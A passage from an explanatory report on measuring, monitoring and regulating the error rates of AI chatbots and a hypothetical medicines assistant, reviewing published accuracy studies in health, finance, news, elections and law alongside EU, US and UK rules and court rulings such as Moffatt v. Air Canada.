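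The same chart would not work for severe errors. Suppose another grader looks only for severe errors, with the same 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If an update tripled the severe error rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, daily flags would rise only from about 308 to 323. Chance alone often produces a change that large.

But if pharmacists check the flagged answers, they will confirm about 8 severe errors on a normal day and 24 after the update. An alarm set to go off at more than 16 confirmed errors would almost certainly do so on the first day. Checking 308 answers takes about five hours. If the pharmacists spent the same time on randomly chosen answers, they would need about two weeks to have a 90% chance of detecting the change, and about 400 patients would get severely wrong answers in the meantime.

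They still need to mark some randomly chosen answers, because the grader may be worse at spotting a new version's mistakes. Confirmed errors could then fall while actual errors rose.

Complaints from patients can reveal a fault but can't be used to measure an error rate, since many patients never learn that an answer was wrong. Regulatory guidance on drug safety likewise advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often side effects occur, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

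### Answers that change over time

A developer can also ask a fixed set of questions every day, as a laboratory runs control samples. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

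The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A few answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

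Asking the same 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, slightly more than the rule of three requires for a 0.2% limit. But the answers cover only 22 subjects, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of the error rate on other questions. The strength of Full Fact's design is that it can detect changes that a single day's test would miss.

An answer can also become wrong while the model stays the same. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, an answer that gives the old maximum becomes a severe error. The developer therefore has to update the reference answers, or the daily test will keep marking the old dose as right.

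### Retesting, restricting and withdrawing

Zhou points out that a system's behaviour can change without a visible change to the product's code, because the provider has updated the model or someone has revised its instructions or the documents it searches. The contract with the provider should therefore require notice of updates, and the developer should test each new version before patients use it.

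Running the old and new versions on the same questions shows which errors are new. Suppose the old version got 90 of 3,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 75 wrong, but 40 of those 75 are questions that the old version got right. Someone should check whether any of those 40 errors is severe, even though the total fell. The developer also needs a fresh random sample to show that the new version meets the limit, and new calibration data for the grader.

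It is easier to decide in advance what would justify restricting or withdrawing the assistant than to argue about it after an accident. If pharmacists mark 300 random answers a day in addition to the flagged ones, they will have marked 9,000 after 30 days. The rules might be:

| What monitoring finds | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| The same severe error in two answers | Declines questions on that subject until a correction passes a test |
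| More than 16 confirmed severe errors among one day's flagged answers | Restores the last version that passed and looks for the cause |
| 10 or fewer severe errors in 9,000 random answers | Continues as normal |
| 11 to 25 severe errors in 9,000 | Refers high-risk questions to pharmacists and marks more answers |
| 26 or more severe errors in 9,000 | Withdraws the assistant |

The last three rows correspond to *AgentAssay*'s three verdicts. With 10 errors or fewer, the upper bound is below 0.2%. With 26 or more, the lower bound is above 0.2%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 29% chance of making 11 to 25 errors in any given period, so withdrawing it at that point would often remove a service that meets its limit. But if withdrawal requires proof of failure, an assistant with a true rate of 0.3% has about a 40% chance of avoiding it. Restricting the service instead reduces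 the harm from either mistake.

Patients also need another way to get answers if the assistant shuts down. Pharmacists would need about 104 shifts a day to answer the same questions at five minutes each, so the developer should keep the last approved version available. This may require the provider to agree not to retire that version without notice.

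## Error rates measured in health, finance, news, elections and law

Most published error rates describe general-purpose chatbots, which people ask about their health, money and voting rights whether or not the chatbots were built for that. These figures go out of date quickly, so they are of little use without a date and a model version. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, lists 338 releases of major models between January 2025 and October 2026, or about 15 a month. Newer versions often do better. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests consistency on easy questions, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 ninth and Fable 5.1 fourteenth.

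### Health

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". To compare this result with the medicines assistant's 0.2% limit on severe errors, a developer would need to know how many of those answers could lead to a wrong dose or a missed interaction. Product names such as ChatGPT also don't identify the model, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the first GPT-6 models between March and September 2026.

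*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results by model for conversations about stroke care. In October 2025, hallucinations appeared in nine answers from OpenAI's o3, three from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two from GPT-5. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had no hallucinations and no critical mistakes. Hallucinations did not reliably predict critical mistakes. The nine o3 answers with hallucinations contained no critical mistakes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one critical mistake without any hallucinations.

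Finding no errors is stronger evidence of a low error rate when more answers have been checked. By the rule of three, no errors in 100 answers gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, which is 15 times the medicines assistant's limit for severe errors.

### Law and medical guidelines

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with harder questions and longer conversations. It used 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Another model asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims.

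In every field except programming, an automated grader looked up the sources and checked up to five claims from each answer. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the citation was wrong or if the source didn't support the claim. A true statement with a wrong citation was therefore an error. The table gives the share of claims that failed:

| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Average of all four fields |
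|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 30.2% |

(The average includes programming, where the grader marked whole answers.)

Web search helped much more with medical guidelines than with law. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions was slightly higher with search, though the difference could be due to chance. Without search, more reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's legal error rate from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, while Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting.

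Search prevents false citations better than it prevents false descriptions of real sources. On questions about research papers, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A reader who checked only that each source existed would miss most of these errors.

In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates also rose over the course of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared in later ones. Testing each question in a new conversation would miss this. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

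The grader itself is a source of uncertainty. Two postgraduates checked its work on ten answers, all about research papers. The grader matched their agreed judgement on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the postgraduates matched each other on 92.5%.

Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from a study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, but they tested general-purpose models, so their results don't show how often a product that searches a legal database is wrong. The models are also old. Anthropic has released five versions of Opus since Opus 4.5, most recently Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

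### Finance

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models five times each on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). Saturn is a British company that sells AI to financial advisers, so it benefits if consumers distrust free chatbots.

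After Saturn excluded one retired model, the average failure rate was 57%. Claude Opus 5, a paid model, had the lowest rate at 39%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a free one, had the highest at 82%. The average rate was 46% on the easiest questions and 88% on the hardest, so question difficulty mattered about as much as the choice of model. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

Most failures were omissions. Missing figures, limits or deadlines made up 18.4% of failures, and omissions that no other category covered made up 37.1%. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules made up 2.3% of failures.

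Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes a pension tax error that could have led to a £17,500 charge. Models also advised people in debt to pay off their highest-interest debts before rent and council tax, which could lead to eviction.

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that omit a detail the answer depends on. For example, one Indian mutual fund returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought directly and 13.97% to those who bought through its more expensive plan. An investor who asks for "the return" could receive either figure, and both are accurate.

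In one experiment, a lookup tool returned a single, ambiguously named figure that was not the one the user wanted. When a user asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, GPT-4.1 reported the change in the funds' assets, which was 2.9 times as large. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, and three small open models each gave 99 to 113 wrong answers out of 126. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers and usually pointed out the problem or asked a question.

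In another experiment, where the question specified the plan and the data labelled every figure, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got every answer right. GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate was 30% in one experiment and zero in the other, largely because the questions and data were less clear in the first. Yadav and colleagues stress that they show how such failures arise, not how common they are. They also found that an automated grader often passed the wrong answers because the figures were in the data.

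MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini for advice on spending and investing. The researchers compared the advice with a model of how people's incomes, jobs and taxes change over their lives, so an answer could do badly even if it got every tax rule right. The chatbots gave sound general advice, such as saving while working and holding diversified funds, but adjusted it less well to shocks such as unemployment.

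### News

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, researchers Mirac Suzgun and James Zou used that day's BBC reports from six regional services to produce 150 multiple-choice questions about details such as exact figures, locations and named sources. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (11.9%) were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly.

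Accuracy averaged 79.3% for questions from the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five. The chatbots often failed to find the Hindi article and relied on an English page about the same subject, although they could read Hindi well enough. For example, the BBC's Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a model found an English page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Answers from a related but different source accounted for 32.7% of all errors, so some "errors" were disagreements between sources.

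The BBC also restricts automated access to its site. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. A chatbot whose developer respects such restrictions is at a disadvantage in this test, even if it answers just as well from other publishers.

The format made the questions easier. Accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. If all six had the same drop, their average error rate would be about 28%.

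False assumptions in the questions caused a much larger drop. The researchers made one detail false, such as who had said something, in some of the US and Canadian questions. Four leading models had answered 88–96% of the original questions correctly. With the false detail, Grok 4 still got 70% right, but GPT-5 got only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the false detail 80% of the time but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

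Google has since released four newer Flash models, most recently Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such errors also have causes other than a model's age. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models repeated false claims even after it had published corrections.

### Elections

In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, asked six models about voting in ten US states (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as how to vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers.

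Seven analysts marked the 1,800 answers to ordinary questions against information from official sources, after a language model had flagged possible errors. The results were:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

(The English figures don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

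GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish. The rates for Meta's Muse Spark were 61% and 38%. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, or longer, but more often left out a deadline, an exception or an acceptable form of identification.

Many errors came from recent changes in the law. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after the election to fix a signature problem on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit of five business days, so a voter who relied on the answer could miss the deadline.

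Models were more reliable when asked about a specific rule. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot that lacks them by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits only nine times, and four of those answers explained the signature check. A test with only narrow questions would overestimate how well the models inform voters.

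The models refuted 91% of false claims in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed only 1–2%. A language model graded these answers, and analysts who checked 5% of them judged its grading to be 92–100% accurate.

The overall error rate is probably higher than it would be for the whole country, because the researchers chose states with recent legal changes or disputes. They also reached five of the models through interfaces for software developers, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have. By Election Day on 3 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released successors to the models tested, so the study doesn't show how accurate the newest chatbots were when people voted.

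### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Error rates depend heavily on the test, so the figures for finance (57%), elections (29%) and news (12%) don't show that chatbots are worse at finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, failed 73% of Saturn's tests, but in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) it was one of the two strongest models on personal finance, with near-perfect accuracy on many topics. In the stroke test, it had one hallucination and no critical mistakes.

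Strict marking explains part of this. Suppose a financial question has ten required points and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently. Under Saturn's rule, the model would fail 57% of such questions. A tester who counted individual points instead would report an error rate of 8%.

HALLUHARD measures errors per claim in most fields, so converting its rates to errors per answer would make them even higher compared with the election results. If each answer contained five claims and errors were independent, a 30% error rate per claim would mean that 83% of answers had at least one error.

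The researchers also chose their questions for different purposes, and neither set is a random sample of what people ask. Fan and colleagues looked for questions that would stay difficult even with web search, because models already scored close to the maximum on older tests. Suzgun and Zou began with ordinary, well-formed questions about widely available news.

Two tests in the same field can measure different things. For elections, the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google AI connected voters with authoritative information less than half the time. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 95% of GPT-5.5's citations for ordinary questions were to government sources. Both results can be true, because a chatbot can take a fact from a government page without sending the voter to the right official website.

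Some tests are too small to give a precise error rate, though they can still reveal dangerous mistakes. The consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, and had its own experts assess the answers. Google objected that a Which? report seemed to be based on just 15 queries. The objection has some merit, since even 15 correct answers out of 15 would leave an upper bound of 18% on the error rate.

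### Would the election answers meet a limit?

A limit for election answers could be based on votes. Suppose that one correct answer in 50 enables someone to vote who would otherwise have failed to, and that one wrong answer in ten costs someone a vote. The benefit b is then 0.02 votes and the harm h is 0.10, so the limit is 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or 16.7%. The table shows how other assumptions change it:

| Correct answers that save a vote | Wrong answers that cost a vote | Limit | Average English answers | Average Spanish answers |
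|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 16.7% | Pass only if incomplete answers count as correct | Fail |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 28.6% | Pass only if incomplete answers count as correct | Pass only if incomplete answers count as correct |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | 4.8% | Fail | Fail |

The result often depends on whether incomplete answers count as errors. De la Fuente and colleagues' marking rules define them as answers that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, which suggests they should count. But their summary describes many of them as accurate answers that left out useful information. Marking the answers again to separate the two kinds would remove much of the uncertainty.

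GPT-5.5 comes closest to a clear pass. In English, 16 of its 150 answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, which gives an upper bound of about 16% on its error rate, just below the limit in the first row. The true bound is higher because seven of the 15 questions were the same in every state, so the answers aren't fully independent. In Spanish, 18% of its answers had these faults, which is above that limit.

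The two shares that determine the limit are guesses. To estimate them, researchers would have to follow people who asked a chatbot about voting, find out whether they voted successfully, and learn what they would have done without the chatbot. Someone who would have read the state's website gains little from a correct answer, so the limit for such users might be closer to the third row. The average also gives each question equal weight, though voters probably ask about polling places far more often than about signature problems.

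### Would the financial answers meet a limit?

For finance, the same calculation can start from the measured error rate and find the level of harm at which a model breaks even. Suppose a correct answer is worth £50, and a failed answer either does no harm or costs the user £17,500, as in the pension example. Claude Opus 5 failed 39% of the time, so it breaks even if the average failed answer costs £50 × 61 ÷ 39, or about £78, which is equivalent to one £17,500 loss in every 224 failed answers. The average model failed 57% of the time and breaks even at one such loss in every 464.

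It is unclear whether real losses are rarer than that. Invented and outdated rules together made up 8.4% of failures. If only those errors caused losses, and one in 20 users who received such an answer lost £17,500, there would be about one loss for every 238 failed answers. At that rate, the average model would fail, and Opus 5 would narrowly pass if its mix of errors were typical. If one in 100 of those users lost the money instead, both would pass easily.

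That share depends on what people do with the answers. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that 16% of consumers use AI for personal finance, mainly to summarise, explain and compare information rather than to make decisions for them. Many may therefore notice a mistake before it costs them money. But it is hard to notice when an answer leaves out a warning, and omissions made up most of Saturn's failures.

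Pass-or-fail marking also hides the value of partly correct answers. An answer that explains a pension rule correctly but omits one deadline may be worth nearly £50 to someone who has years to act, but seriously harm someone whose deadline is next week. Saturn's results would be much more useful for setting a limit if its markers had estimated how much harm each error could do.

Saturn's published averages cover only AI models, so they don't show how often a qualified adviser would include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Advisers, too, could fail many questions under such a strict standard.

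## How regulators and courts can set or enforce a limit

A developer who calculates its own error limit has a reason to make it lenient, because it keeps the revenue while users suffer most of the harm from errors. Regulators and courts can counter this with five instruments, which differ in the information they require and in how developers can game them.

| Instrument | What someone has to find out | Who usually knows it | How to game it |
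|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical minimum | The error rate in real use | The developer | Test on easy questions, define errors narrowly or decline more often |
| No worse than a named comparison | The error rates of the system and the comparison | The developer for the system, often nobody for a human comparison | Choose a weak comparison |
| Duty to set and justify one's own limit | The benefits and harms behind the limit | Users for the harms, though the developer supplies the estimates | Overstate the benefits or choose a flattering measure |
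| Liability for harm | That a wrong answer caused a loss | The victim, who may never realise it, and the developer, who has the records | Disclaim responsibility or settle quietly |
| Ban on unsupervised use | How many errors the supervisors catch | The supervisors' employer, if it checks | Have one person approve thousands of answers |

The FDA's recommended minimum sensitivity for rapid COVID-19 tests is 80%. A numerical minimum is easy to enforce once everyone agrees on what to count. For a language model, everyone would also have to agree on which questions to use and how to treat refusals. A regulator could stop developers from choosing easy questions by keeping its own unpublished set, much as outside organisations send laboratories samples whose values the laboratories don't know.

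US medical device law uses a named comparison. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device can then serve as the comparison for the next one, so small losses can accumulate. If each new version of a medicines assistant were allowed to make 10% more errors than the last, the seventh could make almost twice as many as the original. Comparing every new version with the original would prevent this.

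Requiring developers to justify their own limits suits a regulator who knows less about the product than they do, but it lets them choose how much weight to give each benefit and harm. In the medicines example, if 5% of answers have a minor error, doubling the assumed benefit of a correct answer raises the highest tolerable severe error rate from 0.38% to 0.85%. The regulator should therefore ask for evidence of what users would do without the system, because the benefit of a correct answer depends on it.

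Liability does not require a limit set in advance, but it deters errors only if victims sue. Zellinger and Thomson's figures implied about one claim for every 1,500 wrong diagnoses. If severe errors by the medicines assistant led to claims at the same rate, its developer would pay an average of 0.13 units for each error that caused a patient a loss of 199 units, even if every claim succeeded in full.

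A ban on unsupervised use works even when nobody can measure the error rate. In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, but allowed licensed professionals to use it for administrative and supplementary support. However, people who can't see a professional also lose access to AI therapy.

### The EU: an "appropriate" level of accuracy

The EU's AI Act mainly requires providers to set and justify their own limits. Its accuracy rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. The patient version of the medicines assistant would probably be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

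In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life, but it sets no number. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, and developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the requirement could become stricter as models improve.

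Under *Article 13*, the instructions for deployers (the organisations that use the system) must state the accuracy that testing established and that deployers can expect. They must also state any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. A hospital could compare these figures with its own limit, provided the developer reported errors per answer rather than per claim.

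The Act gives little guidance on how to justify a limit. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes making several of the Act's requirements stricter when the risks are more severe or uncertain. For accuracy, this would support a separate limit for severe errors, and a stricter limit where the developer has little evidence about harm.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It cites late technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

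The same law could weaken the accuracy rules, because a developer who puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. If a new model version counts as a significant change, this could discourage developers from replacing an old model with a more accurate one.

The law also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where developers of Annex I products can skip some of the Act's requirements because product law gives equal protection. The law has already moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Articles 13 and 15 do not apply directly. The European Commission's (2025) proposal on medical devices would amend the same annex. If medical devices followed machinery, the medicines assistant's accuracy duties would come from medical-device law instead.

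### The US: who can review the answer

In the US, regulation of medical software depends heavily on whether the user is a health professional. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition for exclusion is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes another, that the software must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't need to rely primarily on the software.

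Software that advises patients or caregivers is generally a device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance. FDA would therefore probably treat the patient version of the medicines assistant as a device, while the pharmacist version might be exempt. The exemption depends on whether pharmacists can review the basis for an answer, not on how many errors they catch. In the simulation with primary care doctors, reviewers missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

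FDA relaxed its interpretation on 6 January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA did not define that term. A developer might argue that most questions about a standard dose qualify. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA skipped public comment and that the guidance never mentions AI, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

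FDA has not yet settled on an approach to generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

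In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no requirements. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises its 26 questions and main proposals. One proposal would sort devices by what they do, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The patient version of the medicines assistant would rank high on consequences, and it would be more than informational because it tells people what to take.

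FDA also proposes to assess a device's competence much as the medical profession assesses doctors. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety, then undergo clinical checks, such as running alongside normal care without influencing treatment. FDA's reason, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for conventional testing. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) highlights the comparison with doctors. A regulator could assess a model as examiners assess doctors without requiring it to make no more errors than a doctor, and could also set that requirement without using that kind of assessment.

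Lenz mainly criticizes the FDA for discussing how to test a device without explaining how a developer should derive the pass mark. A developer could derive it from the break-even calculation, but the FDA would still have to decide whose estimates of harm to accept.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards is closer. This makes sense for the medicines assistant's minor errors, which monitoring would reveal within days. It is riskier for severe errors, because patients would be harmed while the evidence accumulated. Lenz adds that FDA has made similar offers before but has been reluctant to act on them.

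Getting information about a model is especially hard when one company builds a device on another's model. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device's maker would still have to prove that the device was safe and effective. The maker would therefore remain responsible for the device's errors, even when only FDA and the model's developer could investigate their causes.

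*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Companies are best equipped to evaluate error rates in general, but only a hospital can see whether its staff read the answers before approving them, so it makes sense to hold the hospital responsible for that.

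### The UK: the AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tried out its rules on real products in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies test products under the regulator's supervision. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers the pilot, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. Four of the 40 applicants completed the pilot.

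One of the four, AutoMedica, makes SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions using national clinical guidelines and a drug formulary. It declines if it can't find the answer in those sources. Doctors compared it with GPT-4o without knowing which system had produced each answer:

| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, hallucinations | 0 of 413 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Early version, no answer given | 35 of 413 (8.5%) | 0 of 80 |
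| Later version, hallucinations | 0 of 436 | 23 of 436 (5.3%) |
| Later version, no answer given | 5 of 436 (1.1%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The later version refused needlessly far less often and still produced no hallucinations. But by the rule of three, its true hallucination rate could be as high as 0.7%, more than three times the medicines assistant's limit for severe errors.

These results also show that whether a model meets a numerical limit can depend on how the limit defines an error. Only seven of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations counted as factual errors, and those seven made up 1.6% of its answers. Most of the rest were correct statements that didn't follow the source, or answers that used the wrong guideline. GPT-4o would therefore meet a 2% limit on factual errors but not a 2% limit on hallucinations.

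The pilot report calls the unanswered questions "omissions", but they are abstentions. Its definition of an omission does not cover an answer that leaves out an important warning. It also gives abstentions the lowest severity score, on the grounds that a clinician can't act on an answer that doesn't exist. That score is reasonable if the clinician looks up the guideline, but less so if they are in a hurry and guess.

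AutoMedica also measured consistency by submitting 1,000 questions ten times each. The answers averaged 94% and 97% on two scores of similarity in meaning. But two answers that differ only by a factor of ten in dose could score as very similar, so a regulator would need to compare the doses directly.

In February 2025 MHRA held an online workshop on hallucinations with clinicians, regulators and AI experts. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, describes the discussion. Although MHRA calls it a simulation, participants discussed risks and safeguards, with SmartGuideline as the case study, and did not treat patients. Some proposed three tiers of use:

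- "no-go areas", where an error could be severe and AI should not operate without human oversight
- "caution zones", such as clinical notes and summaries, where people should supervise closely
- "safe zones", such as administration, research support and patient engagement.

The last category is too broad. A chatbot that reminds patients of appointments and one that tells them their dose both engage patients, but only the first is low-risk. Asking the seven questions about use would separate the two.

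Participants also suggested that developers set a threshold before approval, such as a percentage hallucination rate, and monitor it afterwards. They compared balancing hallucinations against missing information to balancing specificity against sensitivity. Some argued that missing information can be just as harmful as hallucinations, especially when clinicians don't know it is missing. SmartGuideline's early version, which failed to answer one question in twelve, would have passed a limit on hallucinations alone.

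Together, the two reports identify several gaps in the rules:

- Existing standards for managing the risks of devices do not explain how to handle hallucinations, varying answers or gradual changes in a model's behaviour.
- They also ignore how easily users can detect an error.
- Regulators have no agreed way to validate text that one model writes and another model grades, which could reinforce shared mistakes.
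- Outputs in a patient's notes also fall under a separate law on health records, and it is unclear how the two sets of duties fit together.
- Clinicians may not know that they can report software errors through the Yellow Card scheme, which also collects reports of drug side effects.

Another of the pilot's projects shows the weakness of relying on supervision. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors medical AI, reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites and found a pattern of over-reliance on AI at one of them. Fatigue, time pressure and distraction contributed. A regulator that required human supervision without checking for these conditions could approve a service whose supervisors rarely disagreed with the AI.

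### Chatbots that nobody sells for medicine or law

Article 15, the FDA's discussion paper and the MHRA's workshop report set no maximum rate of factual errors for a language model. Another authority may have set one for a particular use.

They also have little effect on the general-purpose chatbots that many people already use for medical and legal questions. Medical-device rules usually depend on the intended purpose that a product's maker declares. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit. *Beyond Accuracy: Regulating Hallucination Risks in Generative AI in the EU and US* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) notes that in the EU, general-purpose models face the Act's accuracy rule only when someone deploys them for a high-risk use. The high-risk list covers AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not a chatbot that a tenant asks about an eviction notice.

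The MHRA workshop identified a related problem, "function creep", in which an approved device answers questions outside its scope by drawing on its underlying model's general knowledge. These answers may be correct, but nobody has tested the device for that use.

These rules could push patients towards less accurate systems. Suppose a medicines assistant makes severe errors in 0.2% of its answers, but approval delays its release, and the 10,000 questions a day it would have answered go to a general chatbot that makes severe errors in 0.5%. Patients would get 50 severely wrong answers a day instead of 20. The company that declared a medical purpose and tested for it would also bear all the cost of regulation.

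A regulator could close the gap by looking at how people use a product. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Regulating by use would require usage data that only the companies hold. It could also lead them to refuse all medical questions, which would harm people who have no better source. A rule limited to the most common high-risk questions, such as those about doses and emergency symptoms, would be easier to test and would not affect the rest of the service.

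### Courts and wrong answers

Courts can hold a company liable for a chatbot's wrong answer, whatever purpose the chatbot's maker declared. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

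The decision does not bind other courts. It also sets no tolerable error rate, because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not how often the chatbot was wrong. An airline that could show a low error rate, careful testing and quick correction of errors might have a better defence.

A Georgia court went the other way in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), where ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the claim, and partly because the host had suffered no loss. The judge also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it offered a product that could make mistakes. A patient who relied on the medicines assistant's advice, took a wrong dose and was harmed would have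 a stronger case than the radio host.

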